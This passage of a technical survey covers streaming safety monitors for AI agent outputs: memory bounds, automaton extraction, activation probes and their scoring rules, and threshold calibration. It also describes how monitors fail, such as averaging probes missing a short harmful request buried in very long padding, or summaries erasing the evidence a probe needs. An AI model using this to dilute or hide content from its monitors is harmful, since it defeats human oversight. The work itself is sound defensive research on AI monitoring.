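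*Simple linear attention language models balance the recall-throughput tradeoff* (Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues, 2024) measured how recall depends on state size. Networks read pairs such as "A 4, B 3, C 6" and then had to give the number for each letter. They were trained on sequences of 256 tokens with up to 64 pairs and tested on sequences of 1,024 tokens with up to 256 pairs. Within each design, a larger state almost always improved accuracy. Accuracy also differed between designs with equally large states, and Mamba made better use of limited memory than the older designs H3 and Hyena.

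They also prove that any recurrent model needs a number of bits proportional to the input length to answer all such questions exactly. The proof uses communication complexity, the theory behind the game in which Alice sends Bob the monitor's state.

The table gives their results for models with about 1.3 billion parameters. Their own design, Based, combines a fixed-size state with attention to a short window of recent tokens.

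| Model | Extracting facts from documents (FDA) | Extracting facts from web pages (SWDE) | Questions about a passage (SQuAD) | Common-sense questions with short texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 73.2 | 42.0 | 36.2 | 47.6 |
| Based | 24.4 | 30.8 | 30.5 | 46.7 |
| Mamba | 12.9 | 25.9 | 28.2 | 46.8 |

The models barely differ in the last column, so a builder who tests a monitor only on short texts would miss the difference. All three were trained on only ten billion tokens, which is very little, and the size of the gaps may not apply to later models.

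### What attention costs in memory

A transformer recalls well because each attention layer stores a *key* and a *value* for every token. Later tokens use the key to find a position and retrieve the value stored there. The keys and values together form the *cache*, which counts as state because it records the past.

A layer may have eight key-value heads, which are parallel sets of keys and values. If each key and each value has 128 numbers, at two bytes per number, one token takes 8 × 128 × 2 × 2 = 4,096 bytes in that layer. A model with 32 such layers needs 131,072 bytes (128 KiB) per token, or about 131 GB for a million tokens.

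The text of those million tokens takes only 2.1 MB, and the program can recompute the whole cache from it. The cache is about 62,000 times as large, but keeping it saves the transformer from processing the text again.

*Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares the memory of one attention layer with that of Gated DeltaNet, a newer recurrent layer. The paper's figures are for 32,768 tokens, and the last column extends them to a million.

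| One layer | Memory at 32,768 tokens | Memory at a million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, 32 key-value heads | 537 MB | 16.4 GB |
| Attention, 8 key-value heads | 134 MB | 4.1 GB |
| Attention to the last 4,096 tokens, 8 heads | 16.8 MB | 16.8 MB |
| Gated DeltaNet | 1.1 MB | 1.1 MB |

The Gated DeltaNet layer has 552,960 numbers. These have enough bits to store about 530,000 arbitrary tokens, but the copying experiments give no reason to expect a trained network to store that many.

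If the monitored model is a transformer, it already keeps a cache, and a probe on its activations can benefit from that cache without storing a second one.

### Room for a state without a way to update it

Even a network with ample memory may be unable to compute the next state correctly. In many outputs, the same mark opens and closes a block of program code. To tell whether a command is inside such a block, a monitor has to track whether the number of marks so far is odd or even. This task, known as *parity*, needs only one bit of memory.

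State-space models such as Mamba update each number *h* in the state by a rule of the form

*h*_t = *a* · *h*_(t−1) + *b*,

where *a* and *b* depend on the current token. Parity is easy if *a* can be negative. With *a* = −1 and *b* = 1 for a mark, and *a* = 1 and *b* = 0 for any other token, the number alternates between 0 and 1 as the marks arrive.

At each step, Mamba multiplies each number in its state by *a*, which it keeps between 0 and 1, and adds *b*. If *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 1 for a mark, successive marks give 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875. The numbers approach 2 and, after rounding, stop changing, so the state is the same for odd and even counts. With *a* = 1, the number counts the marks, but a standard 16-bit floating-point number can't count past 2,048 in steps of one. In *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues*, Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2024) prove that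 any finite stack of such layers with fixed-precision numbers fails to tell odd counts from even ones on long enough inputs.

These models fail on other rules because the order of events matters. Suppose an agent works with five files, one of them confidential, and repeatedly swaps the names of two of them. To track the confidential file, a monitor needs five states, or three bits. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, argue that Mamba and its predecessor S4 cannot do this on outputs of every length. They prove that circuits with a fixed number of layers can simulate these models, even if the precision of the numbers grows with the logarithm of the length. According to a widely held conjecture, such circuits can't follow arbitrary swaps among five items.

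Swaps are hard for Mamba because their result depends on their order, whereas Mamba's updates multiply an old number by factors whose product is the same in any order. Transformers have the same theoretical limit even though their cache contains a record of every swap, because storing the history does not help if the network can't work through it.

Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal tested this on three tasks, each with 60 possible states, which take six bits to store. Order doesn't matter in one of the tasks, addition modulo 60. A plain single-layer recurrent network learned all three at every length tested. For the two tasks in which order matters, S4, Mamba and transformers needed more layers as the sequences grew. The conjecture explains this need for only one of the two. For the other, either these designs cannot express a solution with a fixed number of layers or training does not find one.

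Plain recurrent networks and LSTMs apply a nonlinear function at each update, which lets them simulate any finite automaton. Designers of large language models avoid nonlinear updates because they prevent the model from processing all the tokens of a training text in parallel. Parallel processing matters less for a small monitor that reads labelled events, because its input streams are far shorter.

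### Allowing negative factors

Grazzi and colleagues fixed the parity failure by widening the range of the factors from [0, 1] to [−1, 1]. This takes a small change to the formula and no extra computation. They tested it on Mamba and DeltaNet, the predecessor of Gated DeltaNet.

DeltaNet changes the state along one direction at a time. The original version can shrink the state's component in that direction, and the new version can also reverse it. Reversing a component is enough to swap two numbers. For example, (3, 7) is the sum of (5, 5) and (−2, 2), and reversing the second component gives (5, 5) + (2, −2) = (7, 3).

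The networks were trained on sequences of up to 40 symbols and tested on sequences of up to 256. A score of 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing. The table gives the best of three runs.

| Network | Parity | Arithmetic with remainders | The same, with brackets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Mamba, factors from 0 to 1 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Mamba, factors from −1 to 1 | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
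| DeltaNet, factors from 0 to 1 | 0.02 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| DeltaNet, factors from −1 to 1 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.26 |
| sLSTM, a nonlinear recurrent network | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.18 |

Mamba still does badly at arithmetic because it multiplies each number in its state by a separate factor and never mixes the numbers. Grazzi and colleagues prove that a layer of this kind with real factors can't even count modulo 3, since repeated multiplication by a real number eventually settles or alternates between two values. Counting modulo 3 requires a rotation, which DeltaNet-style layers can produce by combining two reflections in different directions.

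The next test used rearrangements of five items, which have 120 possible states. When each input swapped two items, a one-layer DeltaNet with negative factors learned the task fully, while the original DeltaNet with five layers worked only slightly beyond the training length of 32. When the inputs could be any rearrangement, every network failed before length 30.

Spreading each rearrangement over four tokens helped considerably. A five-layer DeltaNet with negative factors then stayed accurate up to about 200 tokens, or 50 rearrangements. A builder who controls the event log can likewise record a complicated event as several simple ones.

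*DeltaProduct* (Siems, Carstensen and colleagues, 2025) builds the extra steps into the network by having each layer make several updates per token. With *n* updates, a layer can rearrange up to *n* + 1 items at once, because rearranging *k* items takes at most *k* − 1 swaps. The running time grows in proportion to *n*. One layer learned to track rearrangements of three items with two updates per token. With one update per token, training succeeded only with three layers, although Siems and colleagues prove that two layers are enough.

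More layers can also make up for a simple update, within limits. *The Expressive Limits of Diagonal SSMs for State-Tracking* (2026) covers networks that, like Mamba, multiply each number in the state by its own factor. They can track a reversible system, such as a set of items being rearranged, if and only if it splits into a chain of parts in which the order of steps does not matter, with one layer for each part. This result must allow complex factors, since real ones can't count in threes. Rearrangements of three items split into two such parts, but rearrangements of five items can't be split this way, so no number of layers is enough to track them.

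A network with too few layers can need much more memory. *On the Expressive Power and Limitations of Multi-Layer SSMs* (2026) studies chains of lookups, in which the result of each lookup is the key for the next. With L layers and L + 3 lookups, a state of *d* numbers with *p* bits each can work only if *d*²*p* is at least of the order N/L³, where N is the size of the problem. With L + 4 layers, the task is easy. If the network can output one intermediate token for each token it reads, even one layer can handle a chain of any length with a state on the order of log N bits.

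### Combining a fixed state with attention

Since recurrent layers are better at tracking a state and attention is better at recall, several recent models contain both. Merrill, Li and colleagues replaced three quarters of the layers in Olmo 3, a transformer of about seven billion parameters, with Gated DeltaNet layers that allow negative factors. They note that two other hybrids, Qwen 3.5 and Kimi Linear, use layers of this kind but without negative factors. They also prove that a hybrid can solve some problems related to running program code that neither kind of layer can solve alone.

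Each new layer takes about a fifteenth of the memory of the layer it replaced, which used attention to the last 4,096 tokens. On RULER, a standard test of long-text skills, the hybrid scored 85.0 at 64,000 tokens, compared with 70.9 for Olmo 3. Much of this gain came from a difference in how the two models were extended to long texts. When both used the same method, the hybrid scored 76.9, six points ahead of Olmo 3. At 4,000 tokens, the hybrid scored 92.8 and Olmo 3 scored 95.8.

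A hybrid still doesn't have bounded memory. In a 32-layer model with the eight-head attention described above in every fourth layer, the cache for a million tokens takes about 33 GB instead of 131 GB. The 24 recurrent layers add only 27 MB. To bound the total, the builder would have to limit the attention layers to a window, which would lose exact recall of older text. Based, which limits attention this way, recalled far less than a transformer in Arora and colleagues' tests.

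### Reading an automaton out of a trained network

If a trained network needs only a few of its possible states for the task, a builder can try to recover a small automaton that gives the same verdicts. The standard method is L*, which Dana Angluin published in 1987. It compares prefixes by looking for continuations that lead to different verdicts.

Bhattamishra, Hahn and Kanade (2026), in *Automata Learning and Identification of the Support of Language Models*, describe L* using a list of *access words*, which are prefixes that lead to different states, and a list of *test words*, which are continuations that separate those states. L* can query the network's output on any string, but it also needs a source of counterexamples whenever its current automaton is wrong.

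Suppose the network has learned to flag any deletion that comes before an approval. Both lists start with only the empty word.

1. The network flags "delete" but not the empty word, so "delete" becomes an access word. Every other extension gives the same verdict as one of these two.
2. The program builds an automaton with two states, "not flagged" and "flagged". It wrongly flags *approve, delete*.
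3. Given this counterexample, the program looks for the place where the automaton goes wrong. The automaton is in the same state after "approve" as at the start, but the network flags a subsequent "delete" only in the second case.
4. "Approve" therefore becomes an access word and "delete" a test word.

| Access word | Network's verdict after the access word | Verdict if "delete" follows |
|---|---|---|
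| (empty) | no flag | flag |
| approve | no flag | no flag |
| delete | flag | flag |

The three rows differ, and every further extension matches one of them, so the program returns the correct automaton with three states.

A network can't supply the counterexamples itself, because nobody can check its output on infinitely many strings. In 2018, Gail Weiss, Yoav Goldberg and Eran Yahav addressed this problem for recurrent networks by dividing a network's possible state vectors into a few regions. This gave a second, rough automaton, which they compared with the one from L*. When the two automata classified a string differently, the researchers ran the network on it. Either the string was a counterexample to the L* automaton, or the regions were too coarse and had to be split.

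L*nsp, a method from Bhattamishra and colleagues, builds an automaton for the set of strings a language model can generate, without access to the model's internals. The model's probabilities and a cut-off rule label each point in a string with the symbols that may come next and whether the string may end. L*nsp samples strings from the model and compares these labels with the automaton's.

When the model allows a next symbol that the automaton does not, L*nsp can query the model for a continuation. The model accepts the completed string and the automaton rejects it, so the string is an ordinary counterexample. Querying the model matters because Bhattamishra and colleagues prove that learning automata efficiently from labelled examples alone would break standard cryptographic assumptions.

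L*nsp was tested on transformers trained on 11 regular languages, including parity and bracket strings of limited depth. It usually recovered the right automaton from a modest number of sampled strings. For parity and Tomita-5, the extracted automaton differed from the intended one and helped identify strings that the transformer got wrong. Tomita-5 requires even numbers of both 0s and 1s, so both failures involve telling odd counts from even ones, a known weakness of transformers.

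The method suits labelled events much better than tokens because L* has to examine every combination of state and symbol. With 50 states, 42 kinds of event and up to 50 test words, it needs at most 105,000 queries to the network. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens instead, it could need 250 million.

### What the automaton certifies

The access words and test words prove that the network distinguishes at least as many prefixes as there are access words. A list of prefixes compiled by hand gives the same kind of lower bound.

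Agreement between the network and the automaton is only statistical. The guarantee for L*nsp covers strings drawn from the model's own distribution and assumes the set of strings the model can generate is regular. If an extracted automaton matches the network on 3,000 fresh random outputs, the builder can be 95% confident that they disagree on less than 0.1% of outputs from the same source. Those disagreements may include the outputs an attacker would look for. A recurrent network may track parity correctly for 200 symbols and fail at 10,000, and an automaton extracted from short strings would not show the failure.

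The builder can avoid relying on this agreement by running the extracted automaton instead of the network. Anything the builder proves about the automaton then holds for the monitor in use. In the deletion example, this also reduces the memory needed from 65,536 bits to two. The automaton may contain mistakes copied from the network, but if it has a few dozen states, a person can check every transition and correct any mistakes.

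## Probes that keep a running score over activations

A recurrent monitor has to keep everything it needs in its own state, but a probe can work with one or two stored numbers because it reads the activations of the monitored model, which has already combined each token with the text before it. The probe scores each token and combines the scores by a fixed rule as the text grows, and it needs memory only to combine them.

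### From an activation to a score

A *linear probe* multiplies each number in an activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

*s*_t = *w* · *x*_t + *b*,

where *x*_t is the activation at token *t*, *w* the list of weights and *b* a constant. With three numbers instead of thousands, the activation (1.5, 1, 2), the weights (2, −1, 0.5) and *b* = −1 give 3 − 1 + 1 − 1 = 2. The function σ(*s*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)) turns this score into a probability, here 88%. Training adjusts *w* and *b* on labelled examples and leaves the monitored model unchanged.

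In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) read activations from layer 31 of Llama-3.3-70B's 80 layers, where each token is represented by 8,192 numbers. A linear probe on this layer therefore has 8,193 parameters, counting the bias.

These probes also need little computation. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) estimate that a probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B takes about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate monitor with four billion parameters takes about eight billion. They assume the model has 46 layers of 4,096 activations each, but McKenzie and colleagues list 62 layers of 5,376. With those dimensions, the probe would take about 667,000 operations per token, still about 12,000 times fewer than the separate monitor.

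### Rules for combining the scores

| Rule | Combined score after *t* tokens | What the probe stores |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | *s*_t | Nothing |
| Mean | (*s*_1 + … + *s*_t)/*t* | The mean so far, and *t* if no clock supplies it |
| Maximum | The largest score so far | That score |
| Exponential moving average | E_t = α*s*_t + (1 − α)E_(t−1), with E_0 = 0 | E_t |
| Attention-weighted average | Σe^(*a*_j)*v*_j / Σe^(*a*_j) | Two numbers per head |
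| Maximum of rolling means | The largest mean of any *w* consecutive scores | The latest *w* scores and the largest mean so far |

If the alarm threshold is fixed in advance, a monitor that uses the maximum score needs to store only one bit, which records whether any score has reached the threshold.

A probe's memory use can depend on whether it scores activations before or after combining them. With a linear probe, the mean of the scores equals the score of the mean activation, so the probe can store one running score instead of an activation of 8,192 numbers. This equality doesn't generally hold for the maximum. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) takes the maximum of each number in the activation separately, then classifies the resulting vector. A live version of that method on Llama-3.3-70B would have to store all 8,192 numbers, or 131,072 bits at 16 bits each.

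An *attention probe* gives each token two numbers. The value *v* is the evidence for the pattern, and the attention score *a* determines how much the token counts. Each pair of weight lists that produces these numbers is a *head*. The formula seems to require a fresh pass over all earlier tokens whenever a new one arrives. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, show how to avoid this. For each head, the probe stores the current average A and the total weight Z. When a token arrives:

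1. It adds e^*a* to Z.
2. It calculates the new token's share of the total, β = e^*a*/Z.
3. It replaces A with A + β(*v* − A).

Suppose the first token has *a* = 0 and *v* = 2, so Z = 1 and A = 2. The second token has *a* = ln 3 and *v* = 6, so Z rises to 4, β is 3/4, and A becomes 2 + 0.75 × 4 = 5. The full formula gives the same result, (1 × 2 + 3 × 6)/4. A probe with ten heads stores 20 numbers, or 640 bits at 32 bits each, for a text of any length.

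Kramár and colleagues store the logarithm of Z because Z can become too large for the computer's number format. As Z grows, each new token adds less to the logarithm, until the addition is lost to rounding. If every attention score is 0, a standard 16-bit logarithm stops growing once Z reaches about 512. From then on, β stays at 1/512, and the attention average becomes a moving average that gives old tokens less and less weight. With 32 bits, this happens only at about two million tokens.

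The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further tests combines two of the rules. It calculates attention-weighted averages within windows of ten tokens and takes the largest. It must store a weight and a value for each token in the window for each of its ten heads, a total of 200 numbers or 6,400 bits, plus the largest result so far.

### How fast a moving average forgets

In an exponential moving average, a score *k* tokens old has a weight of α(1 − α)^*k*, and all scores at least *k* tokens old have a combined weight of (1 − α)^*k*. With α = 0.5, the newest score counts for half, the one before it for a quarter, and everything before the last seven tokens for 0.5^7, or less than 1%. After a single score of +10 among zeros, the average rises to 5, then halves with each token and falls below 0.01 nine tokens later.

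In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues use this rule to detect prompts that ask for help with biological weapons. They chose α = 0.5 because it did best in preliminary experiments. They average the probabilities σ(*s*) rather than the scores, and the final result is the highest value the average reaches in the prompt.

When the running average is taken over probabilities, a single token can trigger the alarm only if the threshold is low. If the average starts at 0, a token with a probability of 1 raises it to 0.5, and it takes four such tokens in a row to pass 0.9. Kramár and colleagues instead average the raw scores, which have no upper limit. If the background score is −1, a single token with a score of +10 raises the average to 4.5.

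A smaller α gives the probe a longer memory without requiring more storage. An old score's weight halves every 69 tokens at α = 0.01 and every 693 tokens at α = 0.001. Setting α = 2/(*w* + 1) matches the average age of the scores in a window of *w* tokens. For a window of 16 tokens, α is about 0.12.

### Why averages miss short passages in long texts

A mean gives every token the same weight, so a long harmless text can hide a short harmful passage. If 200 tokens in a prompt of 900,000 score +10 and the rest score −1, the mean is (2,000 − 899,800)/900,000, or about −0.998, compared with −1 for a prompt without the passage. In a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the same 200 tokens give a mean of +1.2, and the mean is above zero for any prompt shorter than 2,200 tokens.

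A probe could in principle detect the difference of 0.002 with a threshold just above −1. If the scores were independent with a standard deviation of 1, the mean of 900,000 of them would vary by only about 0.001. But the average scores of two harmless prompts on different subjects can easily differ by far more than 0.002.

Attention lets the probe give harmful tokens more weight, but their share of the total still depends on how many other tokens there are. Suppose the attention scores of 200 harmful tokens are 3 higher than the rest, so that each counts about 20 times as much. Together they have 83% of the total weight in a prompt of 1,000 tokens, but only 0.4% in a prompt of 900,000. To reach half the weight, their scores would have to be 1.4 higher than the rest in the short prompt and 8.4 higher in the long one. Training only on short prompts does little to push the probe toward the larger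 margin.

The maximum has the opposite weakness, because false alarms become more likely as the text gets longer. If each harmless token had an independent chance of one in 100,000 of crossing the threshold, the probe would raise a false alarm on 1% of texts with 1,000 tokens and on 99.99% of texts with 900,000. To keep the rate at 1% on the longer texts, the chance per token must be about one in 90 million. Averaging over a short window reduces the effect of isolated high scores and keeps distant text from diluting the result. But any score based on a short window is weaker when the content it should detect is spread thinly over a long text.

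### A test on very long prompts

Kramár and colleagues tested these rules on probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes read activations from a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The main training set had 3,175 prompts, none of them long. For each design, the researchers trained 100 probes from different random starting weights and kept the one that did best on a separate validation set, which also had no long prompts. They used the same validation set to choose the probe's threshold.

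The long test prompts were short requests surrounded by program code from public repositories. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. Another test used conversations about computer security that became harmful over several turns, and similar conversations that stayed harmless.

| Probe | Harmful long prompts missed | False alarms on harmless long prompts | Harmful conversations missed | False alarms on harmless security conversations |
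|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 99.13% | 0.5% | 63.32% | 8.20% |
| Attention | 87.88% | 0.0% | 35.91% | 3.28% |
| Moving average, α = 0.5 | 1.73% | 13.55% | 5.41% | 75.41% |
| Maximum for each head, added up | 0.4% | 7.76% | 30.50% | 3.28% |
| Rolling windows with attention (selected) | 3.03% | 1.23% | 26.25% | 11.48% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 1.34% | 1.17% | 29.34% | 4.92% |

The results for long prompts match the calculations closely. The mean and attention probes missed nearly everything. The moving average missed little but raised many false alarms. The selected probe avoided both problems. Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, prompted to classify the same long texts, missed 6.06% and raised false alarms on 0.7%.

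In Kramár and colleagues' table, the attention probe raised no false alarms on long prompts and missed most of the harmful ones. This contradicts their claim elsewhere in the paper that attention probes raise too many false alarms on long texts.

The last row shows that the attention probe did not fail for lack of memory. Training on long prompts cut its miss rate from 87.88% to 1.34% by changing only the weights, and the probe still stores two numbers per head. This training cost 22 times as much, because the activations of such long prompts do not fit into the training hardware's memory. The rolling windows achieved almost the same results without training on long prompts.

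Changing a probe's scoring rule after training is risky. In one experiment, a probe trained with attention had its average replaced with maxima. It then missed no harmful long prompts but flagged 43.97% of the harmless ones.

The small differences in miss rate among the first five probes on long prompts mean little. The rates are consistent with a set of 231 prompts, in which 1.73% is four prompts and 3.03% is seven. The difference in false alarms between the moving average (110 of 812 prompts) and the selected probe (10 of 812) is much more reliable, though it depends on the threshold. With a setting that put less weight on misses, the moving average missed 4.76% with 4.19% false alarms, while the selected probe missed 9.96% with 0.37%. The mean and attention probes still missed over 90%.

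These results are all for prompts. Kramár and colleagues did not test whether any of the probes can flag a model's output partway through, and they list probes on outputs as future work. The calculations about dilution also apply to outputs, but the error rates measured on prompts may not.

### Different tasks favour different rules

On shorter texts, averaging over the whole text can work best. McKenzie and colleagues trained probes to recognise high-stakes conversations, such as requests for medical advice, where a model's answer could have serious consequences. They trained on synthetic data and tested on six other datasets with texts of at most 4,000 tokens. Attention did best overall, with the mean and a similar weighted average close behind. The last-token probe consistently did poorly. The maximum and the maximum of rolling means over 40-token windows nearly matched the best probes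 on only one dataset, of conversations between doctors and patients.

McKenzie and colleagues suggest that whether a conversation is high-stakes often depends on the whole conversation, while a maximum score is set by its most alarming words. This fits the contrast with the long prompts, where a harmful request took up a tiny part of the text and the rest was irrelevant.

Other comparisons disagree about the last token. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* looked for environmental, social and governance topics in sentences. The last token worked best for environmental topics, while the maximum worked best for the other two. The paper suggests that the environmental task was easy enough for the last token's activation to summarise the sentence.

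*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) found that taking the maximum probe score over all tokens was worse than reading the last token in all six cases, by up to 0.10 AUROC. But it fitted the probes at the last token. The paper notes that the result shows only that such probes do not transfer to other positions, and a probe trained on all tokens might do better. This is a reason to train a probe with the scoring rule it will use, or at least a similar one.

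### Training a probe on a growing output

A live monitor must give a score after every token, but the training labels usually describe the complete output. Suppose two outputs have the same harmless beginning and only one becomes harmful later. Ordinary training labels the shared beginning as harmful in one case and harmless in the other, which pushes the probe's estimate there towards 50%.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues solve this with two changes to training. They first average the scores over the latest 16 tokens, so that a single high score has little effect. They then calculate the probe's total error as a weighted average of its errors at all positions, where each position's weight is e^*z* and *z* is its averaged score.

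If an output has averaged scores of −4, −4 and +3 at three positions, their weights are about 0.001, 0.001 and 0.998. If the output is labelled harmful, the third score is right and the first two barely count. The total error, measured by the usual logarithmic loss, is about 0.06, compared with 2.7 if all positions counted equally. If the output is labelled harmless, almost all the weight is on the one wrong score, and the error is about 3. The probe can therefore give low scores to the harmless beginning of a harmful output with almost no added error, while a confident false alarm at any position adds a lot. This suits a live monitor, which may stop the output at the first alarm.

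After training, the probe replaces the 16-token window with an exponential moving average so that it stores only one number instead of a buffer of scores. The researchers used the window for training because it worked well and was easy to implement.

The researchers tested the design on about 7,000 exchanges from people who had tried to obtain dangerous information from a model. The probe read activations from all layers of Claude Sonnet 4, and each version's threshold was set to flag 0.1% of a public collection of ordinary conversations. Each change on its own reduced the number of harmful exchanges the probe missed, and both together reduced it most. Windows of around 16 tokens worked best. Much shorter or longer windows made the probe worse, as did using fewer layers.

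In this test, unlike the Gemini test, the probe scored the model's replies as well as the requests. But the exchanges had at most 20,000 tokens, so the test doesn't show how many false alarms the moving average would raise on an output of a million tokens.

A live monitor that uses a plain mean can also raise an alarm too early. After one token, the mean is that token's score, so a single high score can trigger an alarm even if later scores would have brought the mean back down. During training, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues leave out positions before the first full window, except in outputs shorter than 16 tokens. A builder can apply the same delay when the monitor is running.

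### Probes with more state of their own

Some newer monitors store more than a moving average. *AERIC* (2026), which looks for implicitly harmful dialogue, smooths its scores with a moving average and also stores a vector that summarises the user's prompt. The vector takes far more memory than the average, but its size doesn't grow with the output.

*TRACE* (2026) passes the activations through a small recurrent network, which gives each token a hazard *q*_t between 0 and 1. The monitor then keeps a cumulative risk

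R_t = 1 − (1 − *q*_1)(1 − *q*_2) … (1 − *q*_t).

The cumulative risk is a single number, and the monitor can update it by adding (1 − R)*q* for each new token. Unlike a moving average, it can never fall. This preserves early evidence, but small hazards on harmless text also accumulate. If every token has a hazard of one in 10,000, the risk reaches 63% after 10,000 tokens and 99.995% after 100,000. To keep it below 10% over a million tokens, the hazards must average about one in ten million. The recurrent network would have to learn to output hazards this low throughout long harmless outputs.

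*ROM* (2026) detects when a model reasons for longer than a task needs. It has a recurrent state, but it also attends over all earlier activations, which requires storing 4,096 bytes per token. Its memory therefore grows with the output, as a transformer's does, and reaches 4.1 GB at a million tokens.

### Memory borrowed from the monitored model

A moving average takes 32 bits, and with α = 0.5 it retains almost nothing from more than ten tokens back. A probe that uses one may still respond correctly to an event thousands of tokens earlier, because the current activation can contain information about that event. For example, if an agent's activation when it sends a payment represents whether anyone has approved the payment, the probe can flag an unapproved one from that activation alone, without storing any state.

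This does not contradict the lower bounds on memory, because the probe's input already contains information about the past. In a transformer, the activation at each token depends, through the cache, on all earlier tokens still in the context window.

The game between Alice and Bob shows that the bounds apply to the probe and the model together. If Alice runs the agent and the probe on the first part of a stream, Bob needs both the probe's 32 bits and the model's cache, or the text from which to rebuild it, to continue. The 32-layer transformer described earlier satisfies the bound of 1,000,001 bits for repeated invoice numbers with the cache entry for a single token, which has 1,048,576 bits.

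When an invoice number appears for the second time, attention can find the first occurrence, so the activation only has to represent that there was one and doesn't need to contain the whole list of past invoices. If the monitored model is instead a recurrent network with a 65,536-bit state, that state and the probe's memory together are still too small to store the list.

A small probe can therefore be part of a system with a very large memory. The probe itself adds only 32 bits, since the model needs its cache anyway, and ten thousand such probes add 40 KB. But which patterns the monitor can detect also depends on the model's memory and on whether the model's activations make the relevant information available to the probe.

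Training rewards the model for producing good outputs, which may not require the information a monitor needs. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) points out that each activation contains only a compressed and filtered version of the earlier text, so combining activations from many positions can recover information that no single one retains. A linear probe is further limited to information that a weighted sum can extract.

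The results on harmful conversations suggest that activations carry some of the context, but the evidence is weak. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected uses ten tokens at a time and caught about 74% of conversations that became harmful over several turns. Since these conversations ended with openly harmful requests, the last turn alone may often have been enough for detection. A builder can measure how much a probe depends on older text by recomputing the activations from only the latest 1,000 tokens and checking how much the scores for a pattern change.

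The model can also gather the relevant evidence at one position, so that the probe needs no running score. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues end the prompt with a question asking whether it contains harmful biological information, and read the activation at the last token. In their tests, this did about as well as the moving average, while the mean did worse than even their smallest separate classifier. By their illustrative figures, the question adds about 3% to the model's own computation, compared with 0.1% for the moving average. A live monitor would have to repeat the question throughout the output.

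A probe that relies on the model's memory also loses information when the model does. If an agent replaces its earlier work with a summary, later activations depend only on the summary and what follows. If the summary omits a manager's refusal of a payment, the probe can no longer read the refusal from the activations, and a moving average of earlier scores can't recover it. A separate automaton that reads the payment log would still store the refusal in one or two bits of state.

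## Setting the memory budget and testing on long outputs

A builder who knows how much memory each pattern needs still has to decide whether to limit memory at all. The text of a million-token output takes only about 2.1 MB, so storing all of it is usually simplest for a single agent. A memory bound is worth adding only if something other than storage is the constraint.

### When the bound matters

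Monitoring a long output usually takes a lot of computation because the monitor rereads earlier text. A language model that rereads an agent's whole output after every 1,000 tokens reads about 500 million tokens in a million-token run. If it reads only the latest 10,000 tokens at each check, the total falls to about 10 million. Keeping the model's cache avoids the rereading, but the cache can take up 131 GB of memory.

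Delay matters when the monitor has to approve an action before the agent carries it out. At 10,000 tokens per second, rereading a million tokens takes 100 seconds, while an automaton needs one table lookup.

The law or a contract may also limit how long a company can keep text. If the company must delete customers' messages after a day and the agent's task lasts a week, the monitor can rely only on what it is allowed to keep about the older messages. Two bits that record whether anyone has approved a deletion reveal almost nothing, but a list of invoice numbers may fall under the same rule as the messages.

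### How false alarms grow with length

Longer outputs also give a monitor more chances to be wrong. Suppose it makes *N* independent checks on a clean output, each with probability *p* of a false alarm. One check stays silent with probability 1 − *p*, and all of them stay silent with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*. The probability of at least one false alarm is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*,

which is close to 1 − e^(−*Np*) when *p* is small.

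| Checks per output | *p* = 10^−4 | *p* = 10^−6 | *p* = 10^−8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| 100,000 | 99.995% | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| 1,000,000 | Almost 100% | 63% | 1% |

If a check has a one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm and runs on every token, it flags 63% of clean million-token outputs. To flag at most a share α of clean outputs, the false-alarm rate per check, *p*, must be about α/*N*, where *N* is the number of checks per output. For α = 1% and a million checks, that is one in 100 million. Checking once per 1,000 tokens raises the allowable rate to one in 100,000.

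Real checks are not independent, because neighbouring ones read nearly the same text, and this can greatly change the share of clean outputs that the monitor flags. Suppose the average false-alarm rate is still one in a million per token, but alarms come in runs of 50 tokens. A million-token output then contains 0.02 such runs on average, so the monitor flags only about 2% of clean outputs. Or suppose all false alarms come from the 1% of outputs that discuss computer security, where the rate is one in 10,000. The monitor then flags almost all of those outputs and no others, which is about 1% of clean outputs.

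If a monitor checks an output *N* times, each with false-alarm probability *p*, the probability of at least one false alarm is at most *Np*, even if the checks are dependent. A rate of α/*N* per check therefore keeps the probability for the whole output at or below α. But that rate may be far stricter than necessary, and a stricter threshold misses more patterns. The builder can't tell from the rate per check whether it is too strict, so they should measure false alarms on whole outputs.

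### Setting the threshold on whole outputs

*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple way to do this. The monitor receives a safety score at each step and raises an alarm the first time the score falls below a threshold. A clean output causes a false alarm if its lowest score is below the threshold, so the builder needs only that score from each clean output for calibration.

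With *n* clean outputs, of which a threshold flags *k*, the method picks the highest threshold that satisfies

(*k* + 1)/(*n* + 1) ≤ α.

The added 1 in the numerator allows for the chance that future outputs will look worse than the sample. With 999 clean outputs and a limit of 1%, the threshold can flag at most nine of them. No threshold meets that limit with fewer than 99 clean outputs.

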